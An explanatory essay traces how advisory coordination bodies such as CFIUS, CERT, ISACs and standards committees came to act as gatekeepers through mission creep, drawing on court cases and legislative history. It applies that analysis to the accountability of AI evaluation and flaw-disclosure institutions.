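# How technical coordination bodies become gatekeepers, and how AI evaluation and disclosure institutions could be held accountable

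## Four kinds of coordination body and what they were set up to do

A coordination body is an organisation that shares information, gives technical advice or agrees on standards, but has no power to permit or forbid anything. Examples include the committee that monitors foreign investment in the United States, the teams that help universities and companies respond to computer attacks, and the engineering panels that write standards for safe products. Some of these organisations later came to decide what may go ahead. Governments are now setting up similar bodies to test AI models and collect reports of their flaws.

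On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. He expressly disclaimed any mandatory licence, pre-clearance or permit for AI models, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Ten days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, received a government letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The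 department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

The letter was an export control, and no testing body issued it. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government unit that tests AI models, is also part of the Commerce Department, and government testers had probed Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. A developer that voluntarily submits a model for advice is therefore dealing with a government that can stop the model in other ways, such as through export controls.

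### The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, 1975

Foreign ownership of security-related firms first caught the attention of Congress in the 1970s, when investors from OPEC countries were buying a growing share of American assets, according to Global Insolvency's *CFIUS Review of Foreign Investment in U.S. Industries*. President Gerald Ford responded on 7 May 1975 with an executive order creating the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS. The order (White House, *Foreign Investment in the United States*, 1975) gave the committee six members of at least assistant secretary rank, one each from the State, Treasury, Defense and Commerce departments and two from the president's economic staff. The Treasury's representative chaired the committee and could invite other departments, but investors had no seat.

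Ford told the committee to monitor how foreign investment affected the country and to coordinate policy on it. The committee was to arrange analyses of trends, give guidance on how foreign governments should consult the US government before making large investments, and consider proposals for new laws. It had no budget of its own, and its members were already on their departments' payrolls. The Commerce Department's costs under the order were mainly for collecting data. For one year, the Treasury could cover them from its Exchange Stabilization Fund, a reserve it keeps for currency operations.

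The committee could only make recommendations, which went to the National Security Council and the Economic Policy Board. Ford's order did not require investors to notify the committee, answer its questions or wait for its opinion, and it left existing agencies' regulatory and enforcement powers unchanged. But the committee could choose its cases from the start, because the order told it to review any investment that, in its own judgment, might have major implications for the national interest.

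### The CERT Coordination Center, 1988

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the Internet to about 6,000 computers. William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the people at Berkeley and MIT who were trying to stop it. Scherlis then wrote a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". Twelve days after the worm struck, a DARPA deputy director ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They reached an agreement that led to the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, with its Coordination Center at the institute (Claims Journal, *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988*, 2015).

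CERT had no formal members. It served researchers who used the Internet and worked through personal contacts. In June 1989 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, counted a core of five people and more than 100 specialists on call. *CERT* (1990), an article in the Software Engineering Institute's magazine, reported over 600 contacts in industry, government and research by March 1990. DARPA funded CERT, which expected to need that money for three to five years, until the Internet community valued the service enough for CERT to find other funding.

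Users could reach staff by telephone at any hour. Staff worked out how serious a reported incident was, told the affected sites what to do, and passed on news of flaws and fixes. Most of the trouble came from weak passwords and known fixes that nobody had applied. Scherlis compared the team to a fire department, whose prevention work matters most in the long run, although the public mainly notices the fires.

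A fire department can usually enter the building, but CERT "has no authority, although it can make recommendations", GAO reported. Its officials knew that they would have to earn credibility before anyone acted on their advice. According to GAO, programmers at Berkeley sent out a repair for a hole in a common file-transfer program in October 1988, but other vendors of the same software had not released one. In November and December, intruders used the hole to get into machines at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and at Mitre, a research corporation, that still lacked the repair. Publishing a fix also alerts attackers to the flaw, and they can exploit it on any machine whose manager has not yet installed the fix. CERT could warn both vendors and managers, but it could not make a vendor write a patch or a manager install one.

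### The first information sharing and analysis centers, 1998 onward

Ten years later the worry had spread from research networks to banks, power grids and water systems. On 22 May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998) on protecting such critical infrastructure. He made market incentives the first choice, with regulation only where the market had materially failed. He told officials to "strongly encourage" companies to set up an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which they would design themselves and use to exchange warnings. Clinton offered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a possible model because it combines technical expertise with a mission that is neither regulation nor law enforcement. A separate centre at the FBI would investigate crimes.

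The directive envisioned a single ISAC, but industries preferred their own, and by April 2004 there were 15, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004). The banks' ISAC opened first, on 1 October 1999, and only licensed banks and other regulated financial firms could subscribe. *Nation's banks create private computer security system* (Bridis, 1999) reported that sixteen firms with combined assets of $4.5 trillion had joined at the opening, and that they paid between $13,000 and $125,000 depending on how many employees used the service. In return, they got urgent alerts by e-mail, pager and mobile phone, and could see whether an odd event on their own network was also happening to others.

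The centres were soon funded in very different ways. By 2004 the financial sector's centre offered five grades of membership, from free to $50,000 a year, and had taken $2 million from the Treasury to widen its reach. The electricity industry's reliability council ran a centre out of its own budget, as did the chemical manufacturers' association, while the telecommunications centre worked inside a government office with government watch staff. The source of funding still affects who can take part. After the ISAC for state and local governments lost its federal funding, dozens of states and more than ten thousand local jurisdictions left within eight months because they could no longer afford membership, Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2026.

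Joining an ISAC was voluntary, and so was reporting to it. Gregory Baer, the assistant Treasury secretary who worked with the banks, called the financial ISAC "an important experiment, but still just an experiment" in Senate testimony excerpted in USIS's *U.S. Government Officials on "I Love You" Computer Virus* (2000). When the Love Bug e-mail worm arrived in May 2000, only a few member firms reported it, because the others were too busy or assumed that everybody knew. The ISAC's pager alert also did not reach every member.

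### Voluntary standards committees

Standards committees are much older and far more numerous than the other three kinds of body, and no single founding document covers them. A standard is an agreed technical description, such as the dimensions of a screw thread or the way to test a helmet. In the United States, private organisations write most standards through committees of manufacturers, customers, engineers and officials. A 2004 US statute on standards organisations lists the procedures they are expected to follow: openness, a balance of interests, due process, a route of appeal and consensus. The organisations typically get their money from members' dues and sales of the finished documents, and participants' employers pay for their time.

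The government is one participant among many, though a large one. Thousands of federal representatives sit on these private-sector-led committees, according to The Auditor, a trade magazine. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how federal agencies work, has long encouraged them to take part. In Circular A-119, its policy on the subject, OMB (1998) judged that standards from voluntary consensus bodies often suit federal purposes. A later revision, OMB (2020), gives the reasons: agencies benefit from private expertise and need fewer standards that only the government uses.

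A standards committee can publish and revise a standard, but it has no inspectors and cannot fine a company that builds its product some other way. A standard gains force only when a customer, an insurer or a legislature requires it.

### AI evaluation and disclosure institutions

An AI evaluation institution tests AI models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Testing a model before its developer releases it is called pre-deployment evaluation. The two best-known government examples are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. Private organisations do similar work. Anthropic listed the US government, UK AISI and several outside groups among those that spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch.

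Government employs the testers at these institutes, and a small number of developers choose to give them access. The developers are not members, as banks are of an ISAC. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI entitled it to receive major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not cover other leading developers or provide for telling the public about the tests. The tests produce findings that the developer may use to strengthen its safeguards and the government may use to learn about upcoming AI developments. Neither institute began with the power to demand a model or hold back a release.

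Disclosure institutions receive flaw reports, which describe weaknesses that somebody could exploit, and incident reports, which describe things that have already gone wrong. They check these reports and pass them to people who can act. The usual method for flaws is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells those able to fix the problem and publishes after an agreed delay. CERT did much the same for ordinary software. The delay exists because of the dilemma of the Berkeley patch.

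The newest American example is the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June 2026 to find and repair software flaws at scale, with voluntary participation from industry. The Treasury leads it alongside the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Its funding is less clear. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also warned that a federal store of sensitive model details and threat data would be a target, a risk the early CERT hardly faced.

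### Why governments chose coordination over regulation

Speed is one reason. Ford needed only a signature, CERT existed within two weeks of the worm, and Trump gave his officials 30 days to form the clearinghouse. But the advantage shrinks when private firms have to agree among themselves. The first ISAC opened more than 16 months after Clinton's directive, following what Baer called an arduous period of technical, legal and organisational negotiation.

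Expertise is another reason to set up a coordination body. A regulator must know enough to write a rule and to judge whether a firm has met it, but in new technical fields the people who know enough mostly work elsewhere. When DARPA (1988) announced CERT, it argued that the Internet had too many kinds of machine and network for any single organisation to keep the necessary knowledge in-house, so the centre would organise experts from other organisations. The problem is worse in AI, because much of what is known about an unreleased model is known only to the company that trained it.

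The third reason, firms' willingness to share, bears most on what came later. A company under attack is reluctant to tell its competitors, as Baer explained to the senators, and it has even less reason to tell an agency that can punish it. The banks' centre therefore removed names and identifying details from every submission, partly so that regulators could never learn which bank was in trouble. Richard Clarke of the National Security Council accepted this. "If they choose to give information to the government, that's nice," he told Bridis. The company that built the network said that most institutions signed up as soon as it had demonstrated the anonymity. The company had a product to sell, but the banks did pay for it. On this account, the centre's lack of power helped it work, because firms were willing to report to a body that could not punish them.

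How, then, did some of these bodies, which could only advise, become so powerful that people needed their approval? If AI evaluation and disclosure institutions are moving the same way, who will be able to question their decisions, and what consequences could the institutions face?

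## What gatekeeping power and mission creep are, and how to recognise them

A body's founding document does not reliably show whether people need its approval. In 1989 CERT could only make recommendations, and system managers often did not install known fixes. Thirty years earlier, a Rhode Island commission on youth morals could not ban anything either, but a wholesaler pulled paperbacks from the state's shops whenever the commission wrote to him.

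The commission had gatekeeping power, which is the ability to stop or delay someone else's action, or make it costly, by withholding a favourable decision. You can tell whether a body has this power by looking at what happens to someone who ignores it. These consequences fall into six degrees.

| Degree | What happens to someone who ignores the body | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing, apart from any harm the advice warned about | A health department recommends eating more vegetables |
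| Expectation | Nothing in law, but customers, insurers or officials treat them worse | Many shops will not stock a toaster without the UL safety mark |
| Condition of a benefit | They lose money or a privilege that others get | An insurer pays for a stolen bicycle only if the owner used a lock from its list |
| Presumption | They may go ahead, but must prove what others need not prove | An English builder who departs from official guidance on staircases must show in some other way that the stairs are safe |
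| Approval | They break the law, or cannot start, until the body agrees | A driver needs a licence |
| Veto | The body can stop them after everyone else has agreed | A fire marshal closes a concert hall that has all its permits |

UL is a private company that tests electrical goods. No general federal law requires a household appliance to carry its mark, and UL cannot stop anyone from making a toaster. But a manufacturer whose toaster fails UL's tests cannot sell it in any shop that insists on the mark. Those shops turn products away based on the judgment of UL's engineers.

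A formally voluntary or advisory step becomes a de facto approval when the people it affects cannot in practice skip it. This can happen with powers much weaker than those in the bottom two rows of the table, and it can affect some people and not others. A craftsman who sells a few toasters at fairs can do without the UL mark, while a company that depends on supermarkets cannot. Conditions on money work the same way. In its 1990 rewrite of the Clean Air Act, Congress asked the states to run a new permit system for polluting plants. A state could decline, but it then faced a cut in federal highway funds and a federal takeover of its permits, as the D.C. Circuit's *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000) recounts.

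A plant that needs a body's approval must wait until the body acts, whereas a body with only a veto must act to stop the plant. Under the 1990 law, the states approved the permits and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had 45 days to object. If the EPA objected, the state could not issue the permit; otherwise the permit could go ahead. Staff shortages therefore make a body stricter if its approval is required and more lenient if it only has a veto.

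A high rate of compliance is weak evidence of gatekeeping power by itself, because people also follow good advice. Better evidence is that people comply even when the body is wrong, or when they think it is. American courts have had to weigh such evidence, because a government body that only advises can usually skip the procedures legally required of one that decides.

### When officials back their advice with threats

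In 1956 Rhode Island's legislature created the Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, with nine unpaid members whom the governor appointed, to educate the public about obscene publications and to investigate and recommend prosecutions. The commissioners could not seize a book or prosecute anyone, so they wrote to distributors. Max Silverstein & Sons, the exclusive wholesaler in most of the state for four New York paperback publishers, received at least 35 notices before the publishers sued. The notices listed titles that a majority of the commissioners had voted "objectionable" for readers under 18, including *Peyton Place*. In them, the commission thanked Silverstein in advance for his cooperation and usually reminded him of its duty to recommend prosecutions. The police got the same lists, and an officer usually visited him soon afterwards to ask what he had done. Silverstein stopped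 filling orders, had his staff collect unsold copies from shops, and returned them to the publishers.

The state argued that the commission only gave advice. In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court agreed that Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring the notices, but held that his compliance "was not voluntary" and that the system amounted to unconstitutional censorship. Rhode Island's own attorney general conceded that several of the listed titles were not obscene, so Silverstein was withdrawing books he had a right to sell, and adults as well as children lost access to them. According to the commission's minutes, one member suggested calling a police chief to ask why *Peyton Place* was still on sale. The commission listed books without giving publishers a hearing, provided no route to a court afterwards, and never explained what "objectionable" meant.

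Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. He wrote that any distributor who disagreed with the commission could ask a court for a ruling, or keep selling and wait for a prosecution. He added that these were substantial businesses with lawyers, and that a word to the commission would have cured its overbearing letters. The majority answered in a footnote on the publishers' right to sue. A wholesaler who drops a few titles loses too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, while a publisher can lose its whole investment in a book. By writing to distributors instead of publishers, the commission avoided a fight with the people who had most reason to resist.

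The ruling has limits. It concerned speech, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than most business activity. The Court left police free to consult distributors privately when the aim is genuinely to help them obey the law. It also distinguished an older case about a state bulletin of specifications for weights and measures, which was "purely advisory" because nothing in it was coercive. Justice Tom Clark, who agreed with the result, complained that the majority had not told Rhode Island which of the commission's activities could continue. He thought the commission could still publicise its findings and send them to publishers and the police.

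Six decades later the Court considered the same question for an official who had plenty of formal power. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which licenses and fines insurers. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, she sent guidance letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their dealings with the National Rifle Association (NRA) and to manage the "reputational risks". In a press release on the same day she urged them to join companies that had already cut ties with the NRA. *Constitutional Law-Second Amendment-Right to Bear Arms-Blacklisting of NRA*, by the law firm Rieders Travis, reprints the opinion's summary of the NRA's allegations. In one, the chairman of Lockton, an insurance broker, made a distraught call to say that his firm would cut all ties because it feared for its New York licence. The NRA also alleged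 that Vullo had privately offered the insurance market Lloyd's lighter enforcement if it dropped gun groups, according to the Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2024).

The case is difficult because Vullo had a legitimate complaint. Lockton and the insurer Chubb admitted that an NRA-endorsed insurance programme broke state law, partly because it covered intentional crimes, and they paid fines of $7 million and $1.3 million respectively. But they also had to promise not to offer even lawful NRA-endorsed programmes. The trial court thought the letters could be a "veiled threat", while the appeals court found an "even-handed, nonthreatening tone", CBS News reported.

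The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NRA, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The Court asked whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Useful evidence includes the official's authority, the wording of the message and how the recipient reacted. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) draws the line between persuasion and coercion. Officials may still condemn a group as forcefully as they like, and Bloomberg Government's *Financial Regulators See Win in High Court's Narrow NRA Ruling* (2024) stressed that regulators kept considerable latitude.

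The Supreme Court's unanimous decision assumed that the NRA's allegations were true, and the NRA still had to prove them, as The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) pointed out. It never got the chance to prove them against Vullo. The case went back to the Second Circuit, which granted her immunity from the suit in July 2025 in *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025). The court did so because no earlier precedent had clearly forbidden pressure on a business activity such as underwriting, according to Insurance Business' *NRA loses First Amendment appeal as court shields NY regulator*. The Supreme Court refused to hear the NRA's second appeal in February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog.

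### When advice changes someone's legal position

Advice can also bind people without a threat if a law attaches consequences to it. Under the US Endangered Species Act, a federal agency whose plans may harm a protected species must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, which replies with a "biological opinion". In 1992 the Bureau of Reclamation consulted the service about the Klamath Project, a system of lakes, dams and canals in Oregon and northern California. The service concluded that running the project was likely to endanger two fish, the Lost River sucker and the shortnose sucker. It proposed minimum water levels in two reservoirs, and the bureau accepted them. Irrigation districts and ranchers who expected to lose water sued the service.

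The government replied that the plaintiffs were blaming the wrong people, because the bureau made the decision and could reject the opinion. A unanimous Supreme Court disagreed in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that if the bureau rejected the opinion, it would have to put its reasons on record, which would normally require research on the fish that it lacked the expertise to do. It would also lose legal protection, because the service's opinion came with a statement that worked as a permit, making harm to the fish lawful within its terms. Anyone who knowingly harmed the fish outside those terms risked civil fines of up to $25,000 per violation, criminal fines of up to $50,000 and a year in prison. The bureau could therefore ignore the opinion only "at its own peril". The government had also admitted that agencies very rarely went ahead with something that the service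 thought would endanger a species. That could have meant that the service was usually right, so the penalties are the stronger part of Scalia's argument.

Scalia set out two conditions for a court to review the opinion. The agency must have finished making up its mind, and its action must settle rights or obligations or have legal consequences. Hickman (2023) describes this as the framework that courts still use. Another federal court applied it in *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries* (2011) and let insecticide manufacturers challenge a biological opinion that the EPA was required to act on but had not yet acted on.

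The conditions are much narrower than asking what happens to someone who ignores the body, because they count legal consequences. A lost customer or a ruined reputation would not normally be enough. The Court distinguished two cases in which officials had sent the president recommendations he did not have to follow. It decided only that the ranchers could sue, not whether the service was right about the fish. Hylas (2017) also raised the problem, in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, that the condition about legal consequences seems to keep courts from reviewing guidance until an agency enforces it, by which time a cautious company may have been complying for years.

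Power companies and industry associations overcame that difficulty when they challenged an EPA guidance document in *Appalachian Power*. A 1992 EPA rule required permits to include periodic monitoring of emissions where the existing standards had no periodic testing. In 1998 two EPA officials went further in a 19-page guidance document, which directed state officials to examine all the existing standards and add stricter monitoring wherever they judged the existing monitoring inadequate. Relying on the guidance, some states insisted on instruments that measured smoke continuously, although the standard called for a trained observer to look at the plume. The companies also objected that they might have to test smokestacks more often, at a cost that could reach tens of thousands of dollars per test.

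The EPA defended the guidance by citing its last paragraph, which described the document as "intended solely as guidance" and not final. Judge Raymond Randolph answered that the EPA had put the same disclaimer on all its guidance since 1991, and that the rest of the document "reads like a ukase", a tsar's decree. He wrote that a document is binding in practice if officials in the field treat it as controlling, if the agency bases enforcement on it, or if companies and states come to believe that a permit will be invalid unless it complies. Nearly every state had complied. The EPA also seems to have argued that it could change the guidance at any time, but Randolph replied that this is true of every law, including the Constitution. The court struck down the whole document because the EPA had in effect amended its rule without asking the public for comments.

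The EPA already had authority to make rules on the subject, so the ruling corrected how it had acted but did not bar the result. The agency had also weakened its case by conceding that its position on the central point was settled. Later decisions have gone both ways. The same court struck down another EPA guidance document on ozone in 2011 (Justia, *Natural Res. Def. Council v. Envtl. Prot. Agency*, 2011). But the D.C. Circuit (2017) found some EPA provisions on airborne particles not binding and declined to review them. The D.C. Circuit (2019) later called this area of law "byzantine" and admitted that the nature of an agency's action is "too often in the eye of the beholder".

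All four cases concern government bodies. A manufacturer that cannot sell without a private laboratory's mark could not ordinarily rely on the First Amendment's free-speech clause or the Administrative Procedure Act.

### What counts as mission creep

Randolph also described how an agency's demands grow. Congress passes a broad statute, the agency writes broad regulations, and then it issues one explanatory document after another. "Several words in a regulation may spawn hundreds of pages of text," he wrote. The monitoring guidance went through four years of drafts, and by April 1999 the EPA was already drafting a longer technical manual to go with it, including a complex flow chart. In 1992 the EPA had promised to revise any inadequate federal standard itself, through a public process. By 1998 it had handed that work to state permit offices, apparently without ever presenting this as a change.

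This is mission creep on a small scale: the growth of a body's role beyond its founding purpose through steps that nobody ever weighed together as one decision. The term doesn't cover a body that only does more of its original work, or one that takes on a new purpose after an open decision about it.

The best-known use of "mission creep" for an international organisation is Jessica Einhorn's *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (2001). Einhorn, a former managing director of the Bank, argued that its mission had grown too complex for anyone to manage. Governments founded the Bank in 1944 to lend for reconstruction and development, and its early loans paid for projects such as dams, roads and power stations. By 2001 it was also working on health, the environment, corruption and legal reform. Each addition is easy to defend. For example, dams flood forests and displace people, so a lender that finances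 them has good reason to care about both. But someone can accept each of these arguments without agreeing that a single bank should do all of this work.

**Deliberate expansion** leaves a different record from mission creep. When Congress gave the EPA its 45-day veto in 1990, it greatly increased the agency's power over plants, but did so in one statute whose subject was the permit system. In 2005 it similarly provided for the binding reliability standards that NERC, the electricity industry's council, now enforces. People can think either law was unwise without calling it mission creep.

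**Mission push** is the expansion of a body's role under pressure from outside. Sarah Babb and Ariel Buira introduced the idea in *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion* (2005), which examines the International Monetary Fund. The Fund lends to governments in financial trouble and attaches conditions to the loans, and those conditions had spread from budgets and credit to matters such as privatisation and trade policy. Babb and Buira traced much of this to powerful member governments, above all the United States, that wanted the Fund to impose such conditions. The Fund could comply because its rules were vague. Critics who attribute such growth to the staff's own ambition will try to restrain the staff rather than the governments. Push and creep can also overlap. When several patrons each add a task without considering the others' additions, the result is both. If a single patron plans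 a larger role for a body and introduces it in stages, that is only push, because the patron has considered the expansion as a whole.

**Capture** means that an industry has come to control a body and uses it for its own benefit. Mission creep is an expansion of what a body does, whomever it serves. A captured regulator may shrink if its industry wants to be left alone, and a body can creep for decades even if every company it deals with objects.

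The Rhode Island commission shows why one should check each of a body's activities separately against its mandate. In 1959 the legislature gave the commission an added duty to combat juvenile delinquency and investigate its causes. That September the commission surveyed the state's drive-in cinemas, where parked teenagers lacked supervision, and noted that the cinemas supplied car heaters in winter. Although the survey may look like overreach, it was the kind of work the legislature had asked for. The commission overreached by deciding which paperbacks the state's shops could sell, which the legislature had never asked it to do.

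Mission creep can happen without a new rule or an ambitious official. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen distinguish four ways in which institutions change gradually. In displacement, new rules replace the old ones. In layering, lawmakers or officials add new rules beside the old. In conversion, people put existing rules to a new use, as Rhode Island's commissioners did with their duty to recommend prosecutions. In drift, the rules stay the same, but changes in the world alter their effect. If every large retailer began to insist on a safety mark, for example, the laboratory that issues it would gain power over manufacturers without changing its own procedures. Any of these changes can be deliberate, so a slow pace is not enough to prove creep.

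### When a legislature approves every step

Lawmakers may vote for each small addition to a body's powers, so that nobody exceeds their authority and every step is on the public record. Whether this counts as mission creep is a practical question, because CFIUS, the US committee on foreign investment, grew partly through a series of statutes.

Small changes can still add up to mission creep. For example, a legislature might accept any bill that lengthens a review by ten days, because ten days hardly matter. After nine such bills the review takes ninety days longer, although the same members would have rejected a ninety-day extension at the outset. They compared each bill only with the law then in force, not with the original.

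When a legislature gives a body a new power, the vote endorses the body's earlier growth only if lawmakers considered its whole role, and the records should show whether they did. They may have held hearings on that role, rewritten the body's statement of purpose, or estimated the cost of all its powers together. If so, they ratified the earlier growth, and it stopped being mission creep at that point. If they debated only the latest addition, perhaps as one clause in a large bill that had to pass for other reasons, the vote did not endorse the earlier growth, even if members knew about it, because a member can vote for one more power while regretting all the others.

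When officials extend their own role through letters and guidance, critics can say that they took a power nobody gave them. If the legislature voted for each extension, critics can only say that it never considered the extensions as a whole, and the remedy is to make it do so.

### Creep and unwelcome growth

One objection is that people call growth "creep" only when they dislike it. Successful organisations take on work their founders did not foresee, and their admirers call this adaptation. Founding purposes are also vague enough to support either side. The World Bank's defenders can fairly say that health and honest courts are part of development, which has been in the Bank's formal name from the start.

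The objection describes how people often use the word, but the definition given here does not depend on whether the result was good, so people who apply it will sometimes dislike the answer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which President Clinton offered as a model for the first ISAC, began in 1946 as an agency to fight malaria in the American South. It took on venereal disease, tuberculosis, vaccination and eventually chronic illness, much of it one programme at a time. Many people are glad that it did, but much of that growth may well count as creep. Congress chose to give the EPA its veto over permits, so that veto does not count as creep, even for someone who detests it.

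The vagueness of founding purposes is a more serious problem, and the definition does not solve it. Anyone who alleges creep has to say which text they think states the founding purpose and how they read it, then list the steps and look for a decision that covered them all. They cannot rely on the body's own account of its purpose. In its first notice to Silverstein, Rhode Island's commission said the legislature had charged it with preventing the sale of indecent publications to the young, but under the resolution that created it, the commission's job was to educate the public and recommend prosecutions.

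## CFIUS: from watching foreign investment to clearing it

President Ford created CFIUS to monitor foreign investment, and it met ten times in its first five years. It now handles about 350 filings a year, and at the end of 2025 it was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, most of which limit what foreign owners may do with American businesses. Congress made most of this change through four statutes between 1988 and 2018, and officials made the rest themselves. Almost every step followed a dispute about a particular purchase.

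### Conditions without a law behind them, 1975 to 1987

Ford set up the committee partly to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions" on foreign investment, according to a Treasury memorandum quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. Some officials doubted that agencies could lawfully collect the data Ford had asked for, so Congress passed a law in 1976 to settle the question. In 1979 a critic told a congressional hearing that the committee dealt only with the politics of foreign investment and never considered whether it was good for the economy.

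In the 1980s the committee looked into individual deals, mostly at the Defense Department's request. When a Japanese firm tried to buy a specialty steel producer in 1983, the department classified the producer's metals, which went into military aircraft, and the bidder withdrew. In 1985 another Japanese firm sought to buy a company that made ball bearings for the military, and it completed the purchase after agreeing to keep production in the United States. So officials were obtaining commitments from foreign buyers before Congress had given anyone clear power to forbid a purchase.

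### The Exon-Florio amendment, 1988

In 1987 the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, a chip maker and military contractor. The defense and commerce secretaries reportedly asked President Reagan to block the sale, but it was unclear whether he could. Presidents had emergency powers but avoided using them because declaring an emergency would look like a hostile act against the buyer's country, according to *Modernizing CFIUS* (2020) by Heath Tarbert, who held the Treasury post responsible for CFIUS from 2017 to 2019. Fujitsu gave up anyway, and Congress set out to give the president a firmer power to block such purchases.

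The proposal, named after Senator James Exon and Representative James Florio, went into a large trade bill. An early draft covered investments that affected "national security and essential commerce". The Treasury objected that this would turn a military test into an economic one. Reagan vetoed the first version of the bill, partly over that phrase, and Congress took out "essential commerce". Under the final version, the president could block a foreign takeover, or order the buyer to sell, if he found credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security and found no other law adequate to deal with the threat.

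The statute gave the president or his designee the power to investigate deals, without mentioning CFIUS. Four months later, Reagan delegated that job to the committee by executive order. The committee could also recommend that the president stop a deal.

The Treasury issued regulations in 1991 after a public comment period. Companies did not have to notify the committee of a deal, but if they did not, the president could order the buyer to undo it at any time. According to the Congressional Research Service, most firms therefore filed.

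### The Byrd amendment, Dubai Ports and the 2007 act

In the five years after Exon-Florio, the committee investigated 16 deals and a president blocked one. That was in 1990, when President George H. W. Bush ordered a Chinese state aerospace company to sell Mamco, a Seattle maker of aircraft parts. Senator Robert Byrd complained that the committee was not using its latitude, and in 1992 Congress added his amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment required the committee to conduct a full 45-day investigation whenever a foreign government controlled the buyer and the purchase could affect national security.

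The committee and Congress understood this differently. In 2006 DP World, which the government of Dubai controlled, bought the British shipping firm P&O, including its container operations at six American ports. The committee decided during its initial 30-day review that the deal could not affect national security, so it skipped the investigation. Many members of Congress believed that government control was enough to require one. DP World then agreed to a full investigation, but the House Appropriations Committee still voted overwhelmingly to prohibit the deal. DP World sold its American port operations to a unit of AIG Global Investment Group, which had no experience running ports.

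While Congress considered more than 25 bills on the subject, the Bush administration expanded the committee's power on its own. In late 2006 the French company Alcatel needed clearance to buy Lucent, which owned Bell Labs. To get it, the companies agreed that the committee could reopen the case and overturn its approval if they materially broke the terms. Until then, firms had treated clearance as final, and that was a large part of why they volunteered for review. American and foreign business groups objected.

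The following year Congress passed the Foreign Investment and National Security Act, by 370 votes to 45 in the House and unanimously in the Senate. The act established the committee in statute and defined its membership. It required senior officials to certify to Congress that each cleared deal left no unresolved security concern, and required the committee to consider critical infrastructure, such as ports and power grids. It also confirmed that the committee could reopen a cleared case if a company had lied to it or broken a mitigation agreement, which sets out the conditions a company accepts in return for clearance.

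### The 2018 act

Until 2018 the committee could review only purchases that gave a foreigner control of an American business. A foreign investor could buy a small stake in a chip start-up, along with the right to see its technical information, without any review. Members of Congress from both parties worried that Chinese investors were acquiring technology this way. Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), and President Trump signed it in August 2018 as part of the annual defense bill.

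FIRRMA extended the committee's reach to land near military bases and to some non-controlling stakes in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Congress lengthened the initial review from 30 days to 45 and authorised filing fees, which the Treasury later set on a scale rising to $300,000 for the largest deals. Congress also provided $20 million a year and more staff.

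The act also made some filings mandatory for the first time. Companies must now notify the committee of certain investments in critical technology. They must also notify it when a buyer in which a foreign government has a substantial interest acquires a substantial interest in a sensitive American business. Even in these cases, companies need only file before closing and do not have to wait for approval.

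### How a review runs today

If a South Korean company wants to buy an Ohio firm that makes laser sensors, the two companies can file a short, free declaration with CFIUS, which must respond within 30 days. CFIUS may clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review on its own initiative, or tell the companies that it cannot reach a conclusion. In the last case the companies may go ahead, but CFIUS can still review the deal later. CFIUS reported that in 2025 it cleared 92 of 140 declarations and asked for a full notice in 36 cases.

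A notice is longer and costs money. Once the committee accepts it, the steps are as follows:

1. The committee reviews the deal for up to 45 days.
2. If it needs longer, it investigates for up to 45 more days, plus another 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
3. If it finds a security risk, it can negotiate or impose conditions that reduce the risk.
4. If conditions will not do, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

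Clearance gives the companies a "safe harbor", which means the government will not review the deal again unless they misled the committee or materially broke the conditions placed on it.

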